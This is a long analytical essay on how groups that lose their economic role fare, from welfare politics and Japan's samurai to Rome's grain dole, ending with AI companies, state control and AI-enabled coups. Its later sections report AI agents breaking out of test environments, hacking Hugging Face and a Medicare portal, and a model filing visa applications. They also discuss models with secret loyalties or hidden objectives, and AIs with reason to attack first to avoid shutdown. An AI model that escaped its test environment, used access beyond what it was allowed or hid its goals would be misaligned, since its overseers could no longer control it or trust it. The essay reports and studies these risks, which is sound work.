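Voters are less generous to people they think could work. The sociologist Wim van Oorschot (2006) compared surveys from 23 European countries and found that sympathy followed much the same order in all of them. People were most concerned about the old, then the sick and disabled, then the unemployed, and least about immigrants. Research on deservingness suggests that people judge claimants partly by whether they are to blame for their situation, have given anything in return, and seem to belong to the same community.

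Pensioners do well on all of these tests, but single mothers in the United States did badly on them in 1996. Federal law had entitled poor families with children to cash aid since 1935. That year, Congress replaced the entitlement with fixed grants to the states, imposed work requirements, and generally limited federally funded aid to five years in a lifetime. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, estimates that 68 of every 100 poor families with children received cash aid in 1996 but only 21 in 2020. The grants have lost about half their value because they have not risen with inflation.

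The mothers could vote, but they were a small group, and many other voters thought they should have jobs. In *Why Americans Hate Welfare* (1999), the political scientist Martin Gilens traced much of white Americans' hostility to welfare to a belief that most recipients were Black and did not want to work. Congress did not cut pensions in the same law. Supporters of the reform point out that many single mothers found work in the following years, when the economy was booming, but this defence would make no sense in an economy without jobs.

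Even so, governments may go on demanding work after work becomes hard to find. In 2025 Congress told states to make many adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, show that they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, starting by January 2027. By contrast, Dutch firms in the 1970s and 1980s moved many unwanted workers onto generous disability benefits, but the government cut those benefits deeply in the 1990s. Total Dutch social spending fell from 24% of GDP in 1990 to 19% in 2000.

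Voters might be kinder to the jobless if machines took nearly everyone's job, because nobody could call them lazy. The pandemic offers some support for this. In 2020 governments closed workplaces, and a waiter who lost a job was clearly not to blame. Across the OECD, average spending on unemployment benefits doubled from 0.7% to 1.5% of GDP, and total social spending rose from 20% to 23%. In the United States, total social spending rose by 5.7 percentage points, although Republicans held the presidency and the Senate. But the emergency was short, and everyone expected the waiters to go back to work. By 2022 average social spending across the OECD had fallen to about 21%.

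### A pension that depends on wages

American pensioners face a test of their political strength in the early 2030s. Social Security now pays out more than it takes in and covers the difference from a reserve fund. In 2025 its trustees projected that the fund for retirement pensions would run out in 2033, after which income would cover 77% of promised benefits. Congress passed a tax cut a few weeks later, and the programme's chief actuary revised the date to late 2032.

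Pierson's argument assumes that politicians must act to cut a pension, but here the cut happens unless they act, because the law does not allow the programme to pay out money it does not have. Congress faced the same problem in 1983 and agreed on a rescue only months before the money would have run out. It brought forward increases in the payroll tax, taxed some pensioners' benefits, and raised the retirement age to 67 for people then in their early twenties or younger. Existing pensioners lost fairly little. Another late deal seems more likely than a sudden cut of almost a quarter, because tens of millions of people would notice the cut in the same month.

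A collapse in wages would be much harder to fix. The payroll tax takes 12.4% of pay up to a ceiling, so if the labour share of national income fell to 1%, the tax would raise at most about 0.12% of national income. Older people would still have the contribution records that Roosevelt thought would protect them, but the government would have to fund their benefits from another source.

### If most adults never worked

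An earned right would protect the last generation of workers better than their children. A 60-year-old who had lost a job to AI would have decades of contributions, while a 20-year-old would have none, much like the oldest Koreans. But governments can count other things as contributions. South Korea already gives parents pension credit for raising children, and the 2025 reform extended this to the first child. A state could also give credit for caring or studying, or require only citizenship, as the Gulf states largely do.

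Today's taxpayers and pensioners are mostly the same people at different ages, so taxpayers can hope to draw a pension one day. That hope would do less to persuade the people paying if income came almost entirely from capital. A small group of owners would then pay all their lives and never expect to need the money, and few of them would have poor parents they could not easily support themselves. Workers today have a selfish reason to vote for transfers to people without jobs, because most cannot be sure that they or their children will own enough to live on. That reason is strongest before jobs disappear, while people still have wages and the power to strike.

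Voting is the explanation that automation could strengthen, as long as votes still decided what the state did. In Meltzer and Richard's model, a majority with almost no income would choose a very high tax. Like pensioners now, the jobless would also share one overriding interest, and there would be far more of them than there are pensioners. But the owners of AI would be just as focused on keeping their money, and would have much more to spend on politics.

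Pensioners also have allies among workers, who can disrupt the economy by striking. In late 1995 French railway workers halted most trains for about three weeks, and the government dropped its plan to make them work longer for their pensions. Nobody could use a strike this way in a fully automated economy. But strikes don't always decide these disputes. When France raised its pension age from 62 to 64 in 2023, months of strikes and some of the largest marches in decades failed to stop it. In late 2025 a minority government suspended the increase because it needed Socialist votes in parliament to survive.

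## What happened to earlier groups whose services were no longer needed?

Whole groups have lost the role that made them useful, unlike pensioners, who retire one at a time into a society where most other adults still work. These groups include Japan's samurai, the citizens of ancient Rome, Britain's landowners and many indigenous peoples. Their income, legal rights and influence often disappeared at very different speeds.

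### Japan's samurai

The samurai were hereditary warriors who, with their families, made up about 5% of Japan's population. After the country's civil wars ended in the early seventeenth century, they had little fighting to do and mostly worked as officials in 250 to 300 local domains. Each family lived on a stipend, usually of rice, that passed from father to son. In 1868 low-ranking samurai from a few domains overthrew the shogun, Japan's military ruler, and set up a central government in the emperor's name. Within nine years, that government, whose leaders were samurai, had abolished the samurai class.

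In January 1873 Japan's new government introduced conscription for men of every class. Yonekura argues in *The Samurai Company* that this removed the justification for samurai stipends, which lords had paid in peacetime in return for a duty to fight in war. Stipends and similar payments also took up about 32% of government spending in 1872, and the new leaders wanted the money for industry and a modern army.

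Much of the cutting of samurai stipends came before conscription. Nakamura's *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)* reports that by 1871 the domains had reduced stipends by 44%, not counting the lords' own incomes. Many domains took 90% from high-ranking samurai and little or nothing from the lowest. The defeated shogun's retainers had already lost about 82%.

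From December 1873, samurai with small stipends could exchange them for six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds, as Sakeda and Akita describe in *The Samurai Disestablished*. The government soon extended the offer to all samurai with stipends, and about 95,000 people accepted. Abei Iwane, one of the keenest, wrote angrily to the governor of Fukushima in 1874 because local officials were obstructing the exchange. He thought it unjust for samurai to live on unearned income at other people's expense, but most samurai in the area did not volunteer to give up their stipends.

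In August 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory for the rest and paid them entirely in bonds. Nakamura gives the terms:

| Former yearly stipend | Recipients | Average bond | Yearly interest as a share of former income after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen or more | 519 | 60,527 yen | 34–44% |
| 100 to 1,000 yen | 15,377 | 1,628 yen | 46–74% |
| 10 to 100 yen | 262,317 | 415 yen | 88–98% |

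Another 35,304 people, mostly in Satsuma in the far south-west, held stipends they could already sell, and received bonds worth 265 yen on average.

Low-ranking samurai lost the smallest share of their income because they had little left to lose. A 415-yen bond paid about 29 yen a year, or 8 sen a day (100 sen made a yen), while a labourer earned 24 sen a day. A poor family needed at least 100 yen a year. The former lords did much better. In 1869 the government had let them keep a tenth of their domain's revenue as personal income, which was more than many had received before. The richest 67 got more than 100,000 yen each in bonds and remained among the wealthiest people in Japan for decades.

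The government then printed money to put down a rebellion in 1877, and the resulting inflation reduced the value of the bonds, which paid fixed interest. In 1878 it offered to buy bonds back at 64 to 83 yen per 100 yen of face value, and holders sold it 17% of the whole issue in about a year and a half. Nakamura estimates that by then the old ruling class was getting about 35% of its 1869 income from the state, adjusted for inflation. In a sample covering 31% of the bonds, former samurai held less than a fifth of the original amount by 1882–83.

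The samurai lost their legal privileges just as quickly. The government allowed commoners to take surnames in 1870 and to marry into samurai families in 1871, and it banned samurai from wearing swords in 1876. Former samurai kept a separate title, but it gave them almost no benefits. The former lords again did better, receiving noble titles under a new system in 1884 and seats in a House of Peers from 1890.

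Samurai in several regions revolted between 1874 and 1877. The last and largest rising began in Satsuma, where more than 30,000 joined Saigō Takamori, one of the leaders of the 1868 revolution. The government took eight months to defeat them. Country Studies' *Opposition to the Meiji Oligarchy* describes their defeat as the end of serious threats to the regime.

Most of the roughly 400,000 samurai households did not join the rebels. Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, gives two main reasons: old loyalties to separate domains kept the rebels from coordinating, and the government had hired many of the people most able to lead them. Former samurai held nearly 80% of public jobs at first. By one estimate the state hired about 30% of the samurai class, though Nakamura thinks only a small part of the class found such work. Even on the higher estimate, most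 samurai lost their stipends without getting a government salary.

The state also lent former samurai money to start businesses. Of 342 such ventures in one survey cited by Yamada, 46% did well financially, 19% did badly and the rest had mixed results. Kasai Junpachi recruited 37 former samurai to found Onoda Cement, which became one of Japan's leading manufacturers. In their loan request, they described themselves as "ashamed of our birth as samurai" and said they wanted to stop being freeloaders.

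Many individual samurai kept their influence for decades. *Mobility and Continuity of Political Elites over Phases of Regime Change* (Matsumoto and Okazaki, 2017) covers 2,980 people who held noble titles or state honours in 1915. More than 60% of those born before 1868 had fathers who were ordinary samurai, although the share was lower among those born later. One samurai, Abei, became vice-president of the lower house of parliament in 1893. As late as 1965, descendants of samurai were still more likely than other Japanese people to have high incomes and good jobs.

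Some samurai recovered because they were educated and the new state needed officials and teachers. Advanced AI would leave few such jobs, so people who lose their work to machines are more comparable to the samurai who tried to live on bond interest than to those who became officials.

The samurai lost their stipends while members of their own class ran the government. Those officials had salaries and did not need stipends, and ending the payments to other samurai left them more money to spend on other things. Similarly, human politicians who remained in charge after advanced AI might not act for people who no longer had jobs.

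### The Roman grain dole

Roman citizens once served the state as soldiers and mattered to politicians as voters. By the first century BC, the army recruited mostly in the countryside, and Augustus, the first emperor, later made it a permanent professional force. Citizens living in Rome itself became much less important as soldiers, but during the Republic politicians still competed for their votes. In 123 BC the tribune Gaius Gracchus passed a law that let them buy grain from the state every month at a low fixed price, and in 58 BC the politician Clodius made the grain free. The usual ration was about 33 kg of wheat a month, which was more than one man needed but too little for a family.

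Julius Caesar made the deepest cut while Rome still held elections, though he was by then a dictator. Suetonius writes in *The Life of Julius Caesar, 41.3* that Caesar had the population counted street by street with landlords' help, and reduced the number of people receiving grain from 320,000 to 150,000. When a recipient died, an official gave the place to someone not on the list. The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen, in a passage reproduced in Ellopos' *Reform of the Distribution of Corn*, took this to mean that Caesar excluded people who could support themselves, though Suetonius does not mention such a test. Caesar also settled 80,000 citizens in colonies overseas, which may account for part of the fall. Augustus later fixed the number of recipients at 200,000.

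Augustus kept elections but influenced them by recommending candidates. In AD 14, at the start of Tiberius's reign, the Senate took over the choice of magistrates, and the citizens' assembly merely approved its list. The historian Tacitus wrote that the people complained only in idle talk. They kept getting free grain, which emperors replaced with bread in the third century, adding oil and pork. Romans were still getting free food in the fifth century, about 400 years after their last meaningful elections.

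Roman citizens who had lost their votes could still riot, and emperors lived among them. During a food shortage in 22 BC, a crowd shut the senators in the Senate house and threatened to burn it down unless they made Augustus dictator. In AD 51, hungry people pelted the emperor Claudius with crusts in the Forum. Augustus had considered abolishing the grain distributions, but expected that somebody would bring them back to win popularity.

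Farmers in Sicily, North Africa and Egypt sent grain to Rome as tax and rent, so the city lived partly on income that its own residents did not produce, as an oil state does. Rome lost its most important remaining source of grain when the Vandals captured Carthage in 439.

The grain went to citizens in Rome rather than to whoever needed it most. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feeding the City* estimates that recipients and their families made up 520,000 of the 790,000 to 1.09 million people in Augustan Rome, or about half to two-thirds. Those left out included slaves and poor recent migrants. Augustus's last census counted nearly five million citizens, but those outside Rome usually got nothing. Citizens in distant Italian towns had the same legal status as those in Rome but posed no threat to the emperor.

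Rome is the best evidence here that transfers can outlast political power. But the emperors needed human guards to control a hungry crowd, and could not be sure of the guards' loyalty. Recipients could also do little against a strong ruler, as when Caesar removed half of them from the list.

### Britain's landowners

Britain's landowners kept their political power for decades after their farm income began to fall. In the early 1870s, about 7,000 people owned roughly four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Railways and steamships then brought in cheap grain from the American prairies. The price of wheat fell from about 55 shillings a quarter (some 220 kg) in the early 1870s to under 23 shillings in 1894. English farm rents fell by about 25% on average, and by more in the counties that grew the most wheat.

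France and Germany protected their farmers with tariffs. Britain did not, although landowners filled the House of Lords and held many of the most important posts in government. Voters in the towns wanted cheap bread and neither main party was willing to raise its price, so the landowners' rents fell despite their political power.

Most members of Britain's House of Lords had inherited their seats, and they could reject any bill that the elected House of Commons passed. In 1893 they voted down self-government for Ireland by 419 to 41. In 1909 they went further and rejected the budget, which raised taxes on high incomes and introduced new taxes on land to help pay for old-age pensions and warships. The Liberal government called two elections in 1910 and stayed in office with Irish and Labour support. The king agreed to create hundreds of new lords if necessary to pass a bill limiting the Lords'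 powers, and in August 1911 the existing members accepted it by 131 votes to 114. After that, they could delay tax and spending bills by only a month and most others by about two years.

The House of Lords kept its veto for more than 30 years after wheat prices began to fall, largely because any law to abolish the veto needed the Lords' approval. The Lords had also usually avoided fights over taxation, and they lost the veto after using it to protect their own wealth.

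Most of Britain's hereditary lords could still sit and vote in the House of Lords until 1999, and families with coal, city property or shares often stayed rich. Others sold their estates as the top rate of inheritance tax rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919. The historian F. M. L. Thompson suggested that a quarter of England changed hands in the four years after the First World War, though later researchers think this estimate is much too high.

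Landowners are a weak comparison for people who have only their wages, because landowners still had property to live on after rents fell. The lords' veto also differed from a citizen's vote, since a few hundred lords could stop a law on their own and a single voter cannot. But the lords lost their veto because a majority of the elected house opposed them.

### Indigenous peoples under colonial rule

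Carvalho fears that AI could let the rich do without everyone else, and considers colonialism's devastation of indigenous societies the closest precedent and the samurai a milder one. The comparison is based on how new technology overturned a society's way of life and on the loss of culture and purpose that followed.

Some of these peoples had once been useful to the states that later dispossessed them. Native nations in eastern North America supplied furs and fought as allies, and could play the European powers and the United States off against one another. In 1814 Cherokee warriors fought beside the American general Andrew Jackson. After the war with Britain ended the following year, the United States needed allies much less, and its settlers wanted Cherokee land. In 1830 Jackson, by then president, signed a law to move the eastern nations west.

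The Cherokee had a written constitution and a newspaper, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. But neither Georgia nor President Jackson was willing to protect them. In 1838 soldiers began to round them up. The government forced about 16,000 people to leave, and perhaps 4,000 died.

This shows that a legal right may do little to protect its holder when powerful people want what the holder has and do not need the holder. People could face the same problem after advanced AI if companies wanted land and energy that people were using.

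The comparison fails because the Cherokee were outsiders to the state that took their land, while people who lost their jobs to AI would be citizens with votes. The Cherokee could not vote for president or Congress, and many of those who could vote hoped to gain from Cherokee removal. Epidemics had also killed a large part of many indigenous populations, whereas AI could replace workers without any such loss of life.

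Having a vote is not enough to protect a group if other people can always outvote it. New Zealand's parliament gave Māori men the vote in 1867, twelve years before all European men got it, but allowed them only four seats out of more than 70. Māori owned about 80% of the land in the North Island in 1860 and about 40% by 1890. The government confiscated some of the lost land after a series of wars, and settlers and the state bought much of the rest under laws that made it easier to break up collectively owned Māori land.

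Colonised people were not safe even when rulers needed their work. From the 1570s, Spanish officials forced thousands of Andean men each year to work in the silver mines at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can refuse to work, so not everyone whose labour was valuable had economic power.

### Why some groups kept more than others

Four chosen cases cannot establish a rule. Historians remember groups that fell dramatically and could easily miss one that quietly kept its income. The four groups also lost different things. Samurai lost a monopoly on fighting, while Roman voters lost their elections because emperors took control of them, not because a machine or a rival group could replace them as voters.

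| Group | What it lost | What it kept for a time | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samurai | Monopoly on military service, 1873 | Stipends | Under 4 years |
| Citizens in Rome | Real elections, AD 14 | Free grain, later bread | About 400 years |
| British landowners | Farm income, from the 1870s | Veto in the Lords | Over 30 years |
| Cherokee | Value as allies, after 1815 | Their remaining homeland in the east | 23 years |

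Whether a group keeps its support seems to depend more on what it costs than on its past service. Samurai households were a twentieth of the population but took about a third of the state's revenue, which the government badly wanted for other things. Rome, by contrast, could pass much of the cost of its dole to the provinces. Transfers to a whole population without wages would probably take a larger share of public spending than samurai stipends did. Even if AI made the economy much bigger, governments that wanted the money for other things would be tempted to cut these transfers.

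Organisation helped groups that could act together near the centre of power. The crowd in Rome could reach the emperor's palace, while samurai in different domains rebelled separately and lost. People with enough property also did better than those who relied on small payments. A Japanese lord could live on bond interest, but most samurai could not, and many sold their bonds to get by.

All these groups were minorities in the states that ruled them, whereas people left without wages by advanced AI would be the majority. Japanese farmers paid the taxes that funded samurai stipends and had little reason to defend those payments, and most Britons did not own an estate.

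## Would states still control their territory, and whom would they obey?

Japan's government abolished the samurai's stipends, and Rome's emperors kept distributing grain long after they had stopped needing votes. Both could do so because they controlled their territory and had people to carry out their orders. Advanced AI could change either condition. The companies that own the AI might become too strong for governments to command. Or governments might keep control of the companies but replace human soldiers, police and officials with machines. Citizens could then no longer hope that some of those people would refuse a bad order.

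### What governments and companies can withhold

AI companies depend on things that governments can control. A data centre is a large building that needs land, planning permission and a great deal of electricity, and police can enter it. Its owner relies on courts to enforce contracts and protect property, and the same courts can fine the company, freeze its bank accounts or jail its managers. AI companies also need advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's supply, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, so a few governments can influence where the chips go.

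This leverage belongs mostly to the countries where the companies, chips and data centres are located. The United States has nearly all of it. A country that only buys AI services over the internet can ban them or fine a local office, but it may then lose access to them.

Companies know what their AI systems can do and have done, while regulators mostly have to ask them for this information. The companies also employ many of the people who would be best at checking those systems. They are hard to tax and regulate because they can build their next data centre in another country. They can also copy a trained model across a border as a computer file.

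Governments also depend on the companies they regulate. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) mentions agreements in May 2026 to put eight AI companies' systems on the American military's classified networks. Carvalho fears that such companies could one day cut off a country's access to AI, with an effect equivalent to a national strike. Having eight suppliers protects the Pentagon if one makes threats, but not if they all want the same thing. A small country with a single American supplier would be far more exposed, both to the company and to Washington.

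States have regained control of overly powerful companies before. The East India Company ruled much of India and had an army of more than 200,000 by the early nineteenth century. But it needed a charter from Parliament, and in 1772 it needed a loan to avoid bankruptcy. Parliament used that crisis to start supervising the company, later ended its trading monopolies, and transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858. The company's directors and shareholders were mostly in Britain, where Parliament had authority over them. Even so, the process, in which Indians had no say, took 85 years, partly because many members of Parliament owned shares in the company.

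A government's legal authority over a company has little effect without state capacity, the ability to tax, enforce law and carry out policy across its territory. For example, a parliament may have the legal power to forbid a dangerous experiment but no way to find out that a company is running one. Four disputes in 2026 tested authority and capacity, though they involved AI that still falls well short of doing nearly all work.

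### Promises to the White House

For most of 2026 the US government asked AI companies to cooperate on safety rather than ordering them to. A June executive order set up a 30-day review in which security agencies could examine the systems most capable of hacking. Companies could decline the review. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

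In September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

After a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, the president's AI task force told all AI companies to report and fix such behaviour immediately, and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting a few days later, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. So it was unclear what would happen to a company that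 ignored the warning.

In December the companies agreed that by the 31st each would form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. By contrast, publicly traded American companies must publish audited accounts every year, and a public board inspects their auditors.

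It is hard to tell whether the government was unable or unwilling to do more. Congress could make AI audits compulsory, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. But a government that wants AI for its army and wants its companies to stay ahead of China's has reasons not to press them. The accord is weak evidence of how much authority the United States has, but it does suggest that a state can lose some control over companies simply by wanting what they make.

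### Chips for rent

The same government was much firmer about chips. Since October 2022 it had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close this gap. The rule took effect on 19 November.

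Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, would reach it. The largest data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips. Operators cannot avoid the rule by spreading the work over several linked sites.

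The rule applies worldwide, including when a data centre later changes how it uses its chips. A data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips for local customers could need a licence before renting enough of them to a Chinese company. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious because they will soon want newer chips.

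So a state that controls a scarce physical input can give orders to companies far beyond its borders, but its ability to enforce them is less certain. The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, and a Chinese customer could rent through a local front company. In 2024 the bureau had only about a dozen officers abroad to check where American technology ended up. It had also taken four years to deal with remote access.

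The rule also removed the export-control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The previous administration had created the category, and the current one had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The US government has tightened controls on chips, which are hard to move secretly in large numbers, but has dropped a legal tool for controlling weights, the part of AI that is easiest to copy.

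### California goes to court

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in an intrusion lasting two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but told the public of only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

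OpenAI replied that every major AI company faces this problem and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The court has not yet decided the case, but California already seems to have learned things the public did not know. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, less than seven weeks before suing. A company can ignore a White House request more easily than a subpoena from the state where it is headquartered.

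California is relying on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which it passed long before anyone built an AI agent. The penalty for an unfair practice is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted one violation per incident, the total would be:

80 incidents × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI would hardly notice that fine. A judge might instead count every customer whom OpenAI misled, and it has hundreds of millions of them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change how it works and give up any profits from the practices in question. Such an order would matter more than the fine, but the court would need experts who could tell whether OpenAI was obeying it.

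### Three months before Canberra knew

Australia's problem was that it did not know anything had happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

- On 19 June an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance system. It retrieved both public and non-public data.
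- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review covering billions of test and training runs.
- On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Staff noticed the message the next afternoon.
- On 19 September, nine days after the email, the news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute.

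Up to 54 of those 92 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, about 29 more before it told Australia, and nine inside the Australian government. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Services Australia confirmed the security flaw with its own tests but had not noticed the break-in. Hollingworth (2026) adds in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the incident may have compromised three other government systems.

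Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). His government plans an AI safety law in 2027. A duty to report quickly could cut most of the 29 days, and better procedures could cut the nine days. Neither would have helped during the first 54 days, when even OpenAI seems not to have known what its agent had done.

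Governments could use AI to watch for such intrusions, though many would have to buy that AI from the companies they were watching. They could also demand seats on company boards in return for public investment. The gap in knowledge may still grow as AI agents do more work that nobody reviews. But a company with advanced AI would need chips, electricity and enforceable contracts, so a large and determined state would have ways to make it comply. Small states that import their AI can be much less confident of doing so.

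### Soldiers who would not attack

A state strong enough to command AI companies could be very dangerous to its own citizens. One of the oldest protections against a dangerous state is that its rulers need people to use force for them, and those people can refuse.

In August 1991 senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB security service, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, took refuge in the republic's parliament building with a large crowd outside. The plotters planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August. Officers of Alpha, the KGB's elite assault unit, refused to take part because they expected to kill many people. Several army commanders stalled, and the coup collapsed the next day.

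Chinese soldiers had obeyed two years earlier. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against protesters in Beijing, but other officers took over his troops, who helped shoot their way into the city on the night of 3 June. The army killed at least hundreds of people, and perhaps thousands. A military court later sent Xu to prison for five years.

Some simple arithmetic shows why refusal can protect people even when most soldiers obey. If everyone decides independently:

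chance that everyone obeys = (1 − chance that any one person refuses)^(number of people needed)

Refusal by commanders protects people best when the ruler needs many of them and has few substitutes. If each commander independently has a 10% chance of refusing, a plot that needs 20 commanders has only a 12% chance of all of them obeying, while one that needs two has an 81% chance. Real soldiers do not decide independently, and in Moscow, officers' doubts encouraged other officers to wait. In Beijing, the leadership could replace a general who refused.

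Unlike soldiers, a thousand drones running the same software would probably all obey an order or all refuse it. If their designers had made them refuse to fire on peaceful crowds, they might be a better safeguard than frightened conscripts. But if they were built to obey one person, that person would not have to worry about an officer refusing an order, as General Xu did. Whether drones made repression harder or easier would depend on who decided which orders they would refuse.

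### Coups that need few people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, researchers at the think tank Forethought, examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Hadshar later told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run Amazon now needs many people to cooperate, which limits how extreme the plan can be. AI workers could remove that limit, she said.

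The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the leader. A company's managers could give their AI a secret loyalty to themselves, and the government might unknowingly install it in ministries and weapons. Or a small group could get sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stayed out of the way, so a plotter would not need to control a whole army.

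Davidson and colleagues want AI companies and governments to adopt rules that make AI systems refuse to help with a coup, and to do so before automating much of the state. They would have experts test for secret loyalties, and would tighten security so that nobody inside a company could tamper with a model undetected. They would also give several independent bodies access to the most capable AI, so that a parliament or a court could keep up with a president. They would divide control of military systems so that no single official could direct them all.

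Testing for secret loyalties is possible, at least in easy cases. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model's workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. An outside auditor would therefore need much more access than companies usually give. A plotter would also try harder to hide a loyalty than the researchers did.

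Rules against obeying illegal orders are harder to write than they sound. In September 1993 Yeltsin, by then president of independent Russia, dissolved a parliament that opposed him, and the Constitutional Court ruled that he had broken the constitution. Parliament voted to remove him, and its armed supporters attacked the television centre. Yeltsin then ordered tanks to shell the parliament building, which he had defended in 1991, and the army obeyed. A machine instructed to follow the law would have had to choose between an elected president and the country's highest court. Human officers also had to choose, but different officers could reach different answers.

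Several remedies also reduce one danger but increase another. Hadshar gives the example of well-meaning engineers who hide a switch in military AI so that their company can disable it if a president tries to seize power. Audits that remove secret loyalties would remove that switch too. Government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a company less likely but gives officials more opportunity to misuse the technology. Dividing access among several branches of government avoids some of this problem, because it does not require any one branch to be trustworthy.

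Engineers could also try to build machines that citizens can stop, as strikers now stop work by refusing to do it. Each automated factory or weapon might contain a chip that shuts it down unless it keeps receiving a coded permission, and each citizen could hold a share of that permission and withdraw it. But somebody would have to count the withdrawals honestly, and whoever commanded the machines would have good reason to remove the chips.

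Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Hadshar does not expect a country like the United States to abolish the vote. She imagines parties using biased AI from technology companies to choose candidates, who then compete to offer the best handouts to people without jobs. Voters get richer and are content, while a few owners decide foreign policy, investment and much of what people believe. People would then receive transfers even though they no longer controlled the state, as in imperial Rome.

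She also fears that this kind of rule could last much longer than earlier dictatorships. Rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a government with no serious rivals would not face that threat. Several powerful governments might also use AI to enforce a permanent deal among themselves, though nobody knows whether AI could make such a deal binding.

### Retiring into an economy run by machines

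The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could do well even if they no longer ran the economy and could not defend themselves. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a blog post about future robots, he compares this to choosing a country to retire to. A couple who retire to Portugal no longer work and could not fight off the police. They mainly need the Portuguese to respect their property, and shared tastes matter much less.

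Hanson expects AIs to respect human property if they use the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. Machines and their owners would need contracts, courts and secure property to trade. If they seized everything humans owned, every other owner would have reason to fear being next. *The Age of Em* (2016) is about an imagined economy run by computer copies of human brains. In that economy, Hanson expects humans to own a shrinking share of total wealth but still get rich, because their investments grow with the economy.

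This argument is strongest for people with shares, land or savings. A retired person who has none of these lives on transfers. Taking away someone's shares would alarm other shareholders, but cutting a benefit need not. The US Supreme Court ruled in Ephram Nestor's case that workers do not own their future public pensions. Most people would therefore need their own property, or a say over the state, before they could retire as Hanson describes.

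### Giving AIs something to lose

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AIs should have some legal rights for the sake of human safety. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they consider AIs that have their own goals and that people might shut down or retrain at any moment. Each side could then have reason to attack first.

Their argument uses game theory, and simple numbers can illustrate it. Suppose people and AIs each get 3 if they leave each other alone. If one side attacks by surprise, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1 instead of 3.

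If AIs could own property, make contracts and sue when someone harms them, they could trade with people, and peace might bring each side an extra 1 every year. A surprise attack gains 2 at once but ends the trade, so peace is the better choice if the trade would last more than two years. Each side would still attack if it expected an attack, but neither would have reason to start one.

How well this works depends on what people have to sell. If AIs could do almost everything better, a year of trade with people might be worth 0.01 instead of 1, and trade would take 200 years to make up for forgoing the attack. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, because the more capable side gains by concentrating on what it does best. Restrepo's model partly supports this, since human work keeps a positive value in it, but that work also shrinks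 to a tiny part of the economy. AIs might gain more from the land and energy that people use than from anything people could offer them.

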